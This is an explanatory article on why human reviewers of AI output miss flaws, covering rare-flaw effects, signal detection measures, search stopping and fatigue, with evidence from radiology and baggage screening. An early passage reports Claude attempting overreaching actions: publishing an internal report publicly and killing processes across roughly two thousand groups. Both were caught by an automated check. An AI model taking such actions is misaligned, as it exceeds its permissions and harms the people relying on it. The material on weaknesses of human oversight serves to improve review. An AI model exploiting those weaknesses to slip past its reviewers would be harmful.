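# How review conditions and fatigue limit human detection of flaws in AI outputs

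## What reviewers of AI output are asked to do and how their misses are measured

Human review of AI output means that a person checks what an AI system has produced before others rely on it. The output may be a piece of code, a command for the system to run, a letter to a patient or a label on a data point. A flaw is anything the reviewer ought to catch, such as a bug, a false statement, an omission or a dangerous command. Software projects and hospitals use these checks as a safeguard, but reviewers miss many flaws. Psychologists have studied such misses for more than 75 years, mostly in radiologists, baggage screeners and laboratory volunteers. Research on people who review AI output is much more recent, and there is much less of it.

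Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025 for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer about checking, 75% said they check the output at least sometimes, including 13% who said they always do, and 24% said they rarely or never do. These figures are self-reported, and someone who checks every answer can still miss most of the mistakes.

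### Four review tasks

The smallest task is approving a single command. A coding agent is an AI system that writes and runs software with little help, and Claude Code, the coding agent of the AI company Anthropic, can stop before an action and ask the user for permission. The user sees the text of one command, usually in the middle of other work, and may see dozens or hundreds of these prompts in a day. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of them, and most are probably for safe, routine commands. Nobody has a firm figure for the dangerous remainder, but it can be bad. Inside Anthropic, Claude once tried to publish an internal report on a public code-sharing site after an upload had failed, and another time tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand groups of running programs. An automated check stopped both. A user who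 approved the second command would have found out quickly. A user who approved the first might never have known. (In August 2026 Anthropic made that automated check the default for new sessions on most of its individual and team plans, so fewer people now do this job by hand. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.)

Reading a code change is a bigger job. Programmers submit changes as pull requests, which show the lines added and removed and describe the purpose, and a reviewer decides whether to merge them into the project. Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, followed 4,505 merged pull requests by AI agents for 30 days each. Later fixes touched the same files in 22.9% of cases, but demonstrably repaired the agent's own change in only 4.5%. The true rate of flaws must be higher than 4.5%, since the count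 includes only flaws that somebody noticed and repaired within a month. The changes date from December 2024 to July 2025, when agents were much weaker than today's.

Findings conflict on whether agents do worse than people here. In the same projects, the odds of a verified fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' changes as for people's. But *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), which traced bugs back to the changes that introduced them, found that agents introduced bugs at rates comparable to people's and often lower.

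A reviewer may never learn that a merged change was faulty. Of the fixes that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues verified, 69.6% were written by the same agent that wrote the change, so the fix need not involve the reviewer who missed the flaw. It is also possible that no human reviewed the change. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite earlier work by Duma and colleagues in which 61.4% of agents' pull requests had no recorded human review.

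The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) describes clinicians who once wrote messages to patients from scratch and now accept, revise or reject an AI draft, which makes them the "final filter". The draft reads fluently whether or not it agrees with the patient's record, so the clinician has to check it against the record. To learn how many drafts contain a flaw, a clinic would have to pay someone to reread them against the records, so most clinicians work without knowing the rate. They learn that they missed a flaw only if a patient or colleague notices it.

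Labelling looks like the simplest of these tasks, but its correct answers are the least certain. In the study of follow-up fixes, researchers had to decide for thousands of pairs of code changes whether the later one repaired the earlier one. Two people labelled the same 50 pairs and agreed on 45. A language model then labelled the rest, and one of the two people rechecked a sample. Of 60 pairs that the model had labelled as direct fixes, that person judged six to be wrong. Labellers have no answer key to learn from. The only sign of a miss is a second labeller's disagreement, and the second labeller may be the one who is mistaken.

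Radiology has the same problem with feedback. Wolfe (2016) points out in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* that a patient with a missed tumour may leave the clinic without anyone there ever learning of the error. The hardest flaws to catch in AI work also give no obvious sign of error. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes produced correct code, sometimes code that visibly failed its checks, and sometimes code with a silent defect, meaning a flaw that passed the available checks. People readily spotted the visible failures but often missed the silent defects, and were often highly confident when they did.

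### Three suspected causes, and two other explanations

Research on visual search and watchkeeping suggests three ways in which review conditions could produce such misses. The first is the low-prevalence effect, in which people miss a larger share of flaws when flaws become rare. Targets turn up in well under 1% of cancer screenings and airport baggage checks, according to *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026). The second is the subsequent search miss, in which people find one flaw in an item and then miss another. *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”* (Adamo, Gereke and colleagues, 2021) reviews this effect. The third is the vigilance decrement, in which people detect less the longer they watch without a break. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) traces it back to laboratory studies of 1948.

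All of these also appear when people look for tumours, or for a letter T among Ls, so none of them needs a machine author. Automation bias, by contrast, means accepting an output because a machine produced it. One way to tell them apart, in principle, is to show reviewers the same flawed item and tell half of them that a colleague wrote it. If that half catches the flaw more often, automation bias contributed to the misses; if the miss rate is the same, the cause lies in the conditions or in the item.

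In practice, the effects of over-trust and of rare flaws are hard to separate. AHRQ distinguishes automation bias, which it defines as over-reliance on automation, from automation complacency, the tendency to monitor automated systems poorly, especially very reliable ones. But flaws are also rare in a very reliable system. When a reviewer misses the one bad draft in two hundred, the miss alone does not show whether the reviewer trusted the machine too much or overlooked the draft because bad drafts are rare, as a baggage screener might overlook a knife.

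The other rival explanation is lack of expertise, and sometimes it is correct. A reviewer who does not know that a drug is dangerous in pregnancy will approve the draft that recommends it. If the reviewer still sees nothing wrong after someone points out the flaw, the problem was lack of knowledge. But experts also miss things they would recognise at once if someone pointed them out. Wolfe recounts an experiment in which he and his colleagues placed an image of a gorilla in a stack of chest scans and asked 24 radiologists to look for lung nodules. Only four reported the gorilla.

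### Ability and willingness to report

Catching 70% of flaws is weak evidence of a reviewer's skill, because someone who rejects everything catches 100%. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people make decisions on uncertain evidence, addresses this by counting both the flaws a reviewer misses and the sound outputs they wrongly reject.

A reviewer's decision on an item has four possible outcomes. Reporting a flawed item is a hit, and passing it is a miss. Reporting a sound item is a false alarm, and passing it is a correct rejection. The hit rate is the share of flawed items that the reviewer reports, and the miss rate is the share that the reviewer passes. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound items that the reviewer reports.

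Now suppose that each item leaves the reviewer with some amount of evidence that something is wrong. Flawed items produce more of it on average, but the amounts vary, and some sound items look worse than some flawed ones. The standard model draws the two sets of amounts as bell curves of equal width that overlap. The distance between their peaks, in standard deviations, is the reviewer's sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "dee-prime". (Medical papers often use "sensitivity" for the hit rate, which is a different thing.) Somewhere along the scale the reviewer sets a criterion, c, and reports every item whose evidence exceeds it. Locke and Robinson (2021), in *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory*, give the formulas that recover both numbers from the two rates:

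d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. A proportion of 50% becomes 0, about 84% becomes 1, and about 16% becomes −1. A criterion of 0 lies midway between the two peaks, and a higher value means that the reviewer needs more evidence before reporting a flaw.

A reviewer with d′ = 2.5 and c = 0 misses about 10.6% of flawed items and raises false alarms on about 10.6% of sound ones. If the same reviewer grows reluctant to report flaws and c rises to 0.75, misses climb to about 31% and false alarms fall to about 2.3%. Because d′ is still 2.5, the reviewer can tell flawed items from sound ones as well as before, although someone looking only at the hit rate would conclude that the reviewer had become much worse at the job.

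*Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) mainly criticizes research on sustained attention because many studies reported only the hit rate, which can fall because of lower sensitivity or a higher criterion. False alarms distinguish the two causes, since they rise when sensitivity falls and drop when the criterion rises. This method fails if reviewers raise almost no false alarms to begin with, because the false alarm rate then can't fall much further.

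Klein and Feltmate stress another problem, which arises when reviewers stop looking. Suppose the reviewer with d′ = 2.5 and c = 0 approves every second item without reading it. Hits fall to about 45% and false alarms to about 5%. The formulas then give a d′ near 1.5 and a c near 0.9, so the reviewer appears both less able to detect flaws and more reluctant to flag them, even though their performance on the items they read hasn't changed.

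Approval rates are even weaker evidence of how often reviewers miss flaws. If 3% of an agent's commands were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of them, but so would a reviewer who rejected 3% at random and caught almost none of the dangerous ones. Anthropic interprets its 97% approval rate as a sign that many users approve commands by reflex, and notes that the same users reject 39% of Claude's proposed plans. That interpretation is plausible, but measuring misses requires items with known flaws.

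### Where the criterion ought to be

A high criterion is not necessarily a mistake. Let p be the prevalence, the share of reviewed items that contain a flaw. The criterion that keeps the total cost of errors lowest is

c = ln[((1 − p)/p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)] / d′

The first factor is the odds that an item is sound. The second compares the harm of a needless objection with the harm of a missed flaw. A reviewer should therefore demand more evidence before objecting when flaws are rarer or needless objections do more harm, and less when missed flaws do more harm. Dividing by d′ means that the worse a reviewer is at telling flawed items from sound ones, the more they should rely on these odds and harms rather than on the item itself.

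With d′ = 2.5, flaws in 5% of items, and misses and false alarms weighted equally, the best criterion is about 1.18. Over 1,000 items, a reviewer using it makes about 31 errors, compared with about 106 for a reviewer with c = 0. But 24 of those 31 errors are missed flaws, so the reviewer who minimizes total errors misses nearly half of the 50 flaws. If a miss counts 19 times as much as a false alarm, the best criterion returns to 0 and misses fall to about 5. It therefore makes no sense to call a reviewer's criterion optimal without naming the goal, as Maniscalco, Charles and Peters (2024) insist in *Optimal metacognitive decision strategies in signal detection theory*. An employer who counts false alarms and never hears about misses has in effect chosen a goal, probably without meaning to.

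People also adjust their criterion less than the formula recommends. Locke and Robinson reanalysed an experiment in which volunteers told a high tone from a low one and earned four times as much for correctly naming the high one. The best criterion was about −0.4, but volunteers without mood or anxiety symptoms averaged −0.13, about a third of the recommended adjustment.

### Three places where a search can fail

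The measures d′ and c describe the outcome of a review but not how the reviewer reached it. Radiology uses recordings of eye movements to divide misses into three kinds. The reviewer may never look at the flaw, may look at it without recognising it, or may recognise it and decide it is harmless.

*A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* describes how Kundel and Nodine applied the division to radiologists searching chest X-rays for nodules. They counted a miss as a search failure if the radiologist's eyes never landed on the nodule, a recognition failure if the gaze stayed near it for less than 600 milliseconds, and a decision failure if it stayed longer. About 30% of misses were search failures, 25% were recognition failures and 45% were decision failures, so in roughly seven misses out of ten the radiologist had looked at or near the nodule.

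The distinction between the last two is unreliable. Adamo and colleagues argue that different abnormalities take different times to recognise, so a single cut-off will misclassify some misses. When another team had radiologists describe their search aloud, fewer misses looked like deliberate decisions than the timing had suggested.

A code reviewer fails at the first stage by reading the two long files in a change but never opening the short configuration file that switches off a security check. At the second stage, the reviewer reads "less than or equal to" without noticing that the program needs "less than". At the third, the reviewer sees that the agent has deleted a check on user input but assumes that another function now does it. The same failures can occur with drafted messages. A clinician may skip the last paragraph, misread "twice daily" as the "once daily" in the record, or notice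 the difference and assume that a colleague changed the dose.

Eye tracking can separate at least the first stage from the others in code review too. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) studied people reviewing code labelled as written by a language model. It measured how long reviewers spent on a block of code by the total time their gaze rested on it, and treated short jumps between resting points as a sign of close inspection.

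The radiologists' three stages fit AI output only loosely in places, though. Some bugs appear only when someone runs the program on the right input, so looking for them has to include testing. Dissanayake and colleagues found that people who missed silent defects had made only generic checks, had failed to produce evidence that would expose the defect, or had produced it and misread it. These failures are close to the radiologists' three stages but not the same. Omissions fit worst. If a draft leaves out a warning about a drug interaction, no passage in it points to the omission, and the reviewer finds the flaw only by thinking to look for the warning.

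## Why rare flaws are missed more often than common ones

Most research on rare targets goes back to a short experiment that Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner published in 2005 as *Rare items often missed in visual searches*. Volunteers searched pictures somewhat like those on a baggage screener's monitor, answered "present" or "absent", and learned after each answer whether they were right. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to Fleck and Mitroff's *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007).

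This rise in the share of flaws that people miss is called the low-prevalence effect. The number of missed flaws can still fall as flaws become rarer. In 1,000 pictures, missing 7% of 500 targets leaves 35 misses, while missing 30% of 10 targets leaves three. So a more reliable AI system still lets fewer flaws past its reviewers, even if the reviewers get worse. But someone who measures the reviewers' miss rate while the system is unreliable may assume it will stay the same once the system improves. If people reviewed AI output as those volunteers searched pictures, that person would underestimate the remaining misses by a factor of about four.

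Later researchers found the effect in many other searches. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) lists some, including searches for hazards on the road, cancers in mammograms and a horizontal line among vertical ones, but none that involve reading code or prose.

### Two thresholds

In *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, Wolfe and Van Wert (2010) tested whether people who answer "absent" 99 times out of 100 simply get quick and careless with that answer. They put a target in 98% of simulated bags, so that "present" became the routine answer. "Present" answers did not get faster, as they should have if people rush whichever answer they give most often. False alarms did increase, as expected if people now demanded less evidence before answering "present".

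Their explanation is that rarity changes both a searcher's criterion for reporting a target and the threshold for quitting the search. A code reviewer checking a change of ten files, for example, compares each passage with the criterion and either reports a flaw or moves on. The reviewer also gets closer to giving up as the search continues, and declares the change sound on reaching the quitting threshold. When flaws are rare, the criterion rises, so the reviewer lets more of the suspicious passages go. The quitting threshold also falls, so the reviewer stops sooner.

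Modest drops in how many files a reviewer reads and how often they report a flaw they reach can together cause many more misses. Suppose one of ten files contains a flaw, and a reviewer normally reads nine files and reports the flaw 90% of the time when they reach it. This reviewer misses 19% of flaws. If they read only seven files and report the flaw 75% of the time when they reach it, they miss nearly half.

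The timing of people's answers supports the model. When Wolfe and Van Wert varied prevalence, the criterion and the time people took to answer "absent" changed with it, but d′ and the time they took to answer "present" did not. A single criterion for the whole picture can't explain that pattern. In *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Peltier and Becker (2017) had 141 students look for a T among Ls, with a T in 10% of the displays. Students who searched longer before quitting and answering "absent" were much more accurate, with a correlation of 0.79.

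Making people slow down helps less than this correlation suggests. Fleck and Mitroff describe an experiment in which Wolfe and colleagues issued "speeding tickets" for fast answers, and miss rates stayed relatively high. The two-threshold model predicts some of this, since a searcher who looks for longer may still apply the same strict criterion. Fleck and Mitroff suggest that people may simply have waited out the extra time before they began to search.

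Their own data show what a change of criterion looks like. Ten volunteers searched pictures of everyday objects for a tool. They missed 10% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one and 31% when 2% did, while their false-alarm rate fell from 0.70% to 0.06%. From these averages, the formulas give a d′ of about 3.7 in both conditions and a criterion that rises from about 0.6 to about 1.4. By this measure, the volunteers could tell tools from toys as well as before and had only become more reluctant to report them. (The estimate is rough, because a false-alarm rate of 0.06% means about six false alarms among all ten people.)

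The unchanged d′ is hard to reconcile with half of the model, though. Someone who quits early misses targets without seeing them, and that should lower d′, just as approving items unread does.

d′ may not measure detection ability accurately when prevalence changes. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* (Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger, 2019) cites studies in which a related measure, da, worked better. Unlike d′, the version of da favoured in those studies assumes that flawed items vary more than sound ones in how suspicious they look. In the tool search, this version falls from about 3.3 to about 3.0, so an unchanged d′ may therefore hide a small loss of ability. Whether ability has fallen matters in practice because a reviewer who stops reading too early needs different help from one who reads everything but doesn't report suspected flaws.

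### The pooled evidence

In July 2026, Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications, each between a low prevalence of 1% to 30% and a medium one of 40% to 60%. They measured differences in Hedges' g, which is the gap between two conditions divided by the spread of people's scores. The difference in criterion, medium minus low prevalence, was −1.80 (95% confidence interval −2.14 to −1.46), which means people demanded more evidence when targets were rare. This is a very large effect, since psychologists usually call a g of 0.8 large. The difference in sensitivity (d′) was 0.13, and its confidence interval included zero.

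The direction of the shift is among the best-established findings in this field, but its size is less certain. Small studies reported more extreme shifts than large ones, which could happen if small studies with weak results went unpublished. Caruso and colleagues think differences in study design are a more likely reason, and point out that a few unpublished null results would be unlikely to cancel an effect this large. They also had to exclude more than half of roughly 140 eligible comparisons because the publications did not report enough data.

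The shift was also 0.97 larger in studies that told people after every trial whether they were right than in studies without feedback, although the interval runs from 0.08 to 1.86. Caruso and colleagues conclude that laboratory studies with constant feedback may overstate the effect for workplaces that give little feedback.

For AI review, the biggest gap in the evidence is at the lowest prevalences. Most of the low-prevalence conditions had targets in 2% to 5% of items, and few went below 1%. Dangerous agent commands may well be rarer than that, and two ways of extrapolating to such low rates disagree. One uses the pooled data, in which the shift grew by 0.054 for each percentage point of difference between the two prevalences. A drop from 2% to 0.2% is only 1.8 points, so by this method it should hardly matter.

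Mitroff and Biggs (2014), in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, found that detection followed the logarithm of frequency, so each tenfold drop in an item's frequency lowered the detection rate by about the same amount. In their study, people played a game in which they searched for 78 kinds of illegal item. As the Association for Psychological Science reports in *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of the 30 rarest kinds, which each appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

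These results do not strictly contradict each other, since Mitroff and Biggs counted how often each kind of item appeared, while the pooled studies mostly counted how often there was anything to find. Players may also have missed the rarest items because they had hardly ever seen one. The result is still relevant to reviewers of AI output, who are in the same position. A programmer may see ordinary bugs every day but a leaked password only once a year. Mitroff makes a similar point about mammograms, in which any particular sign of cancer can be ten times rarer than cancer itself.

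### Radiologists and airport officers

The pooled analysis found no reliable difference between professionals and students in how far the criterion moved, even though students who search pictures for course credit have little at stake. The most realistic test comes from breast cancer screening.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, added 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, to the normal workload of a hospital's screening service over nine months. This raised the prevalence of cancer only from about 0.3% to about 1%. The 14 radiologists had agreed to take part, but none reported recognising an added case. Between them they missed 30% of the added cancers. Nine months after that phase ended, six of them read all 100 cases in a laboratory, where prevalence was 50%, and missed 12% of the cancers. All six found seven of the 15 cancers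 that had been missed in the clinic, and at least one of them found each of the other eight, so the missed cancers were visible on the mammograms.

The two settings differed in more than rarity. In the laboratory, the radiologists knew they were in a study and that no patient depended on them. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made them less careful. That is plausible, but it may also be easier to concentrate for a single three-hour session than for a working day.

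The false-alarm rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, a difference that could be due to chance. Taken at face value, these rates imply a higher criterion in the clinic (about 0.2 against −0.3) but also lower sensitivity (a d′ of about 1.4 against 1.8), so some of the extra misses may come from something other than a change of criterion. Even so, this is much better evidence about working conditions than another experiment in which people search for Ts among Ls.

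An earlier radiology study, by Gur and colleagues in 2003, found that prevalence made no significant difference to radiologists' accuracy. According to Evans and colleagues, though, the study measured accuracy by the area under a curve that covers every possible criterion, so a shift in criterion would not show up. When Gur's team reanalyzed the data in 2008, they found that the radiologists' confidence ratings had changed with prevalence in a way that fits such a shift.

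Airport officers also miss banned objects more often when they are rare. Hopkin's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes a 2013 study in which newly trained officers searched several sets of bags. Banned objects were common in the fourth set and rare in the first three and the last. The officers did better in the fourth set and kept some of the improvement afterwards. Practice on the first three sets could explain part of the improvement.

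Miss rates have been far higher in undercover tests, in which government agents try to carry banned items through a checkpoint. Peltier and Becker mention a rate of up to 95% for baggage screeners, which comes from a news report on such tests. In the laboratory, rarity usually raises miss rates to 30% or 40%, so it leaves most of the failures in the undercover tests unexplained.

Misses in undercover tests have many possible causes besides rarity. In *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, Donnelly, Muhl-Richardson and colleagues (2019) describe images in which transparent objects overlap in no predictable order, and screeners who look for several kinds of threat at once, often in about six seconds, while passengers queue. Undercover agents also hide things on purpose, and may get a weapon past a body search instead of an X-ray machine. These tests can't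 show that rarity is to blame because they don't also measure how often screeners miss the same hidden objects when half of the bags contain one, as Evans and colleagues did with cancers.

One study of radiologists found the reverse of the usual effect. Nakashima, Kobayashi and colleagues (2013), in *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, had ten radiologists and ten novices search lung scans for three kinds of lesion: a harmless air pocket (in 40% of the scans), a nodule that can be an early cancer (8%), and an obvious cancer (2%). The radiologists missed 4.3% of the harmless lesions but only 1.7% of the nodules and 1.5% of the cancers. The novices' miss rates rose as the lesions got rarer, from 6.7% to 11.5%, but the differences were not statistically reliable.

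This counter-evidence is weaker than it looks. The task was very easy, because the lesions were plain black, grey and white circles, larger than anything around them. Half of all scans contained a lesion, so nobody had a reason to stop searching early. Radiologists often don't mention a single air pocket in their normal work, which could explain why they missed more of those. Still, the result suggests that people who know which targets are serious can keep looking for them even when they are rare. The novices, who had learned only what the lesions looked like, showed no such pattern.

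### Hasty key presses

People may notice many of the targets they report as absent. Fleck and Mitroff suspected that people get so used to pressing the "absent" key that they press it before they can stop themselves, then realise a moment later that there was a target. So they gave ten more volunteers a key to reverse their previous answer. Before corrections, these volunteers missed 8% of tools at 50% prevalence and 27% at 2%, much like the first group. After corrections, they missed 4% and 10%, and the remaining difference was not statistically significant. Even people without the extra key slowed down after a miss, though nobody had told them they had made one, which suggests that they sometimes noticed the mistake.

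Fleck and Mitroff's result has not held up well. If it had, the low-prevalence effect would mostly be a problem in fast laboratory tasks. Fleck and Mitroff themselves doubted that the effect applied to radiologists, who typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray. Peltier and Becker report that other teams, including their own, failed to replicate the result, and that Mitroff himself later published evidence of the effect. Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017) reach a more moderate verdict on the same literature. The chance to correct an answer does reduce misses, but people still miss rare targets more often after fixing their slips. The original study was also too small to rule out a real effect behind the rise from 4% to 10%, since it tested only ten people who each saw 20 rare tools.

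Both views can be right about different kinds of AI review. Approving an agent's command takes one key press, usually the same one as last time, so accidental approvals are likely. Someone who approves a 600-line code change after reading it for twenty minutes probably meant to approve it.

### When people start to see more flaws

Rarity can also have the opposite effect. Levari and colleagues reported in 2018 that people who judged coloured dots one at a time began to call purple dots blue as blue ones became rarer. They found the same with threatening faces and unethical research proposals. This is called prevalence-induced concept change. The criterion fell as targets became rarer, whereas in Wolfe's baggage search it rose.

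Feedback seems to determine whether people show the low-prevalence effect or concept change. Caruso and colleagues describe later experiments by Lyu and colleagues, who used similar judgements and found the low-prevalence effect with feedback and concept change without it. One explanation is that feedback changes how people interpret a long run of "absent" answers. It shows them that the answers are right and that targets are scarce, whereas people without feedback may start to wonder whether they are missing something and lower their standards for what counts as a target.

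Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, found a similar result when people searched for a T among Ls. With feedback, 106 people missed more targets and gave up sooner when prevalence was 20% than when it was 80%. Without feedback, prevalence had no reliable effect on misses or search time among another 98 people, but they raised more false alarms when targets were rare. A prevalence of 20% is high compared with cancer screening, but Caruso and colleagues cite studies of road hazards and cancerous blood cells that also found the low-prevalence effect only with feedback. The blood cell study included experts.

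Evidence suggests that rarity makes reviewers miss more flaws even when they get no feedback. This matters for reviewers of AI output, who seldom learn what they missed and so seem comparable to the people who got no feedback and were little affected by rarity. Fleck and Mitroff gave no feedback either, and their volunteers still missed three times as many of the rare tools. The pooled data also support this. If feedback adds about 0.97 to the shift, the studies without it should still average between 0.8 and 1.8.

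Fleck and Mitroff did tell people in advance how common the targets would be. The mammographers in the clinic also knew that cancer was rare, even if they seldom heard about a miss. People seem to become conservative when they are confident that targets are rare, and trial-by-trial feedback seems to be just one source of that confidence. Experiments with false feedback fit this reading. Peltier and Becker describe one in which researchers told searchers that they had missed a target on 20% of the trials they had correctly called empty. The searchers then found more targets and raised more false alarms.

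Someone who has approved 500 agent commands without visible harm has good reason to think that dangerous ones are rare, but will not have heard about any harm that stayed hidden. If a reviewer objects to sound code, a colleague will probably explain why it was fine, whereas nobody may ever mention a hidden flaw that the reviewer approved. This uneven feedback should raise the reviewer's criterion for reporting a flaw, although the experiments described here did not test feedback of that kind.

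Lopsided feedback may also affect when people stop searching. Becker, Rodriguez and Pontious (2022), in *Quitting thresholds in visual search are impacted by target present detection times*, note that searchers outside the laboratory often know only about the targets they found. They proposed that people then judge how long to search by how long their successes took. To test this, they tracked volunteers' eyes and, at a chosen moment, secretly placed a target near where the volunteer was looking, which let them control how long each success took without changing the pictures. These times influenced when people gave up on empty displays. Similarly, a code reviewer who mostly catches obvious errors in the first few minutes might learn that a few minutes are enough, and never reach the flaws that take half an hour to find.

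Labelling may be the exception. A labeller who has no answer key, sees no consequences and doesn't know how common errors should be is in a similar position to Levari's volunteers. As the AI's labels improve, the labeller might start to reject acceptable ones, and these false alarms would be the problem to look out for. This is a guess based on experiments with dots and faces, but it is easy to check by slipping in some labels that everyone agrees are correct.

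### Is the shift a mistake?

Evans and colleagues think that the response to rarity is probably sensible in most of life. If you believe you have seen a flying saucer, you should want a lot of evidence before you report it. Under the formula for the best criterion, rarer flaws also require stronger evidence, and the effect is surprisingly large. Suppose a reviewer with a d′ of 2.5 checks 10,000 items, and 1% of them contain a flaw. If misses and false alarms are equally bad, the best criterion is about 1.84, and a reviewer who uses it misses 72% of the flaws. The table compares this reviewer with one who approves everything and one who keeps the criterion at zero.

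| Reviewer | Missed flaws | False alarms | Total cost, errors equal | Total cost, a miss counts 99 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 100 | 0 | 100 | 9,900 |
| Criterion of 1.84 | 72 | 10 | 82 | about 7,200 |
| Criterion of 0 | 11 | about 1,050 | about 1,060 | about 2,100 |

If missed flaws and false alarms are equally harmful, the ideal reviewer is barely better than one who never reads anything. The vigilant reviewer in the bottom row does more than ten times as much harm as either, nearly all of it by objecting to sound work.

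But for most safety checks, it is strange to assume that a miss is only as bad as a false alarm. If a miss is 99 times as bad, that cancels the 99-to-1 odds against a flaw, and the best criterion returns to zero. A reviewer using that criterion would miss about 11% of flaws and raise more than a thousand false alarms. A missed cancer is surely worse than 99 unnecessary recalls, or at least many patients would say so. The same goes for missing an agent's command that wipes a live database, compared with asking the user 99 needless questions.

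Fleck and Mitroff's volunteers seem to have been too reluctant to report a tool, even if misses and false alarms were equally bad. With their d′ and a prevalence of 2%, the best criterion would be about 1.0, and they would have missed about 20% of the tools. They missed 31%, though they had been told that it was imperative to miss none. They were already too strict in the higher-prevalence condition, and their criterion then rose by about 0.8, slightly less than the rise of about 1.0 that the formula gives.

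The formula also leaves out time, which is probably much of the reason people stop searching. *Seeing Beyond Salience and Guidance* (2019) describes the decision to stop as a trade-off between saving time and risking a missed target. Suppose one more minute of reading gives a 10% chance of finding a flaw if the item still contains one. If half of the items still contain a flaw, reviewers find one for every 20 extra minutes they spend. If only 1% do, finding each flaw takes 1,000 minutes, or nearly 17 hours. That much time is worth spending to find a leak of patient records, but not to find a spelling mistake.

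So the shift is a mistake when the reviewer misjudges the harm done by misses and false alarms, which can happen for ordinary reasons. The reviewer spends the extra minutes and annoys the colleague, while a missed flaw usually harms someone else, often much later. A reviewer may also judge every flaw by the standard that suits the most common ones. If most flaws in a project are trivial, skimming for those makes sense, but a deleted security check deserves a much lower criterion, however rare it is. Nakashima's radiologists may have made a similar adjustment for severity when they passed over the air pockets and caught nearly all of the cancers.

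## How finding one flaw affects the search for the next

Most experiments on rare targets used pictures that contained one target or none, but AI output often has more than one flaw. An agent that misreads a task can make several mistakes in the same code change, and a drafted letter can get both the dose and the date wrong. People who find one flaw are more likely to miss another, even one they would have caught if it were the only flaw.

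Radiologists noticed in the 1960s that they could miss an abnormality after finding another in the same image. As Adamo and colleagues recount, Tuddenham and Smith supposed that a radiologist who had found one abnormality felt satisfied that it explained the image and stopped looking too soon. The effect became known as satisfaction of search, although nobody tested this explanation for about 30 years.

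In 1990 Berbaum and colleagues set the standard way to measure the effect. They took chest X-rays that showed a real abnormality and made a copy of each with a simulated lung nodule added. Radiologists detected the original abnormality less well in the copies, and since the two versions were otherwise identical, the nodule had to be the reason. Adamo and colleagues cite an estimate that such misses account for up to a third of certain reading errors in radiology.

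Fleck, Samei and Mitroff (2010), in *Generalized "satisfaction of search"*, showed in ten experiments that untrained people make the same errors in non-medical pictures. This was the first demonstration of the effect outside radiology. They concluded that it arises when people think a particular target is unlikely and are under pressure to work efficiently. For example, an airport screener who spots a water bottle might then miss a box cutter. Psychologists later had reason to doubt that searchers were satisfied at all, and they renamed the effect the subsequent search miss, a name that doesn't imply a cause.

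### Stopping too early

Most searchers keep looking after they find one flaw, so stopping early is only part of how a first find affects the search for the next. In 1991, Berbaum's team found that radiologists spent about the same time on images with two abnormalities as on images with one. If they had stopped at the first find, they should have spent less time on the images with two, which gave them two chances of an early find. Another team later tracked people's eyes as they searched for letters and found that they rarely stopped immediately after the first find.

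People who keep searching after finding one flaw may still not look for long enough. Total reading time is a poor test of this because it includes time spent examining and reporting the first find. In a later study by Berbaum's team, readers of chest CT scans, which show the body in slices, spent 9 seconds longer on the slices where the researchers had added a nodule but 12 seconds less on the remaining slices, so their total time hardly changed.

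The best evidence for early stopping comes from *Satisfaction of search* (Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues, 2026), in which 60 volunteers looked for semi-transparent faces hidden in photographs of forests. Each picture contained up to two faces, and the researchers made versions of the same picture with an obvious face, a faint one or both. Volunteers found 58% of the faint faces that appeared alone and 48% of those that appeared with an obvious one.

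Hollingworth and colleagues tested whether people stopped searching early after finding a face. They subtracted the time people spent reporting faces from the search times. Volunteers who missed a faint face had searched for 16.5 seconds when it was the only face, but for 12.8 seconds when they had also found an obvious one. They usually found the obvious face within about 3.5 seconds, so they kept searching for about nine seconds afterwards. Volunteers who searched longer after finding a face tended to miss fewer faint ones, although the correlation was modest (−0.32).

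Eighteen radiologists did a shorter version of the task. They found 69% of the faint faces when these were alone and 50% when there was an obvious face too, so years of practice with medical images did not prevent the effect. The sample was small, and finding faint faces differs from finding tumours. Still, the task shares an important feature with the review of AI output, which is that searchers can't be sure they have found everything and have to decide when to stop. Someone who has read every line of a code change may still have missed a bug, whereas someone searching a display of 25 letters can check each one and know that the search is complete.

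That decision depends partly on whether the searcher expects to find more. Stothart and Brockmole sometimes interrupted people who had just found a target to ask whether they expected a second one. According to Adamo and colleagues, people who tended to expect another target searched longer after finding the first and missed fewer second targets. In *Probing Satisfaction of Search Using a Laboratory Analog of Medical Image Analysis*, Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2023) describe an earlier experiment with the hidden faces in which they varied how many pictures contained two faces. People missed more second faces when such pictures were rare.

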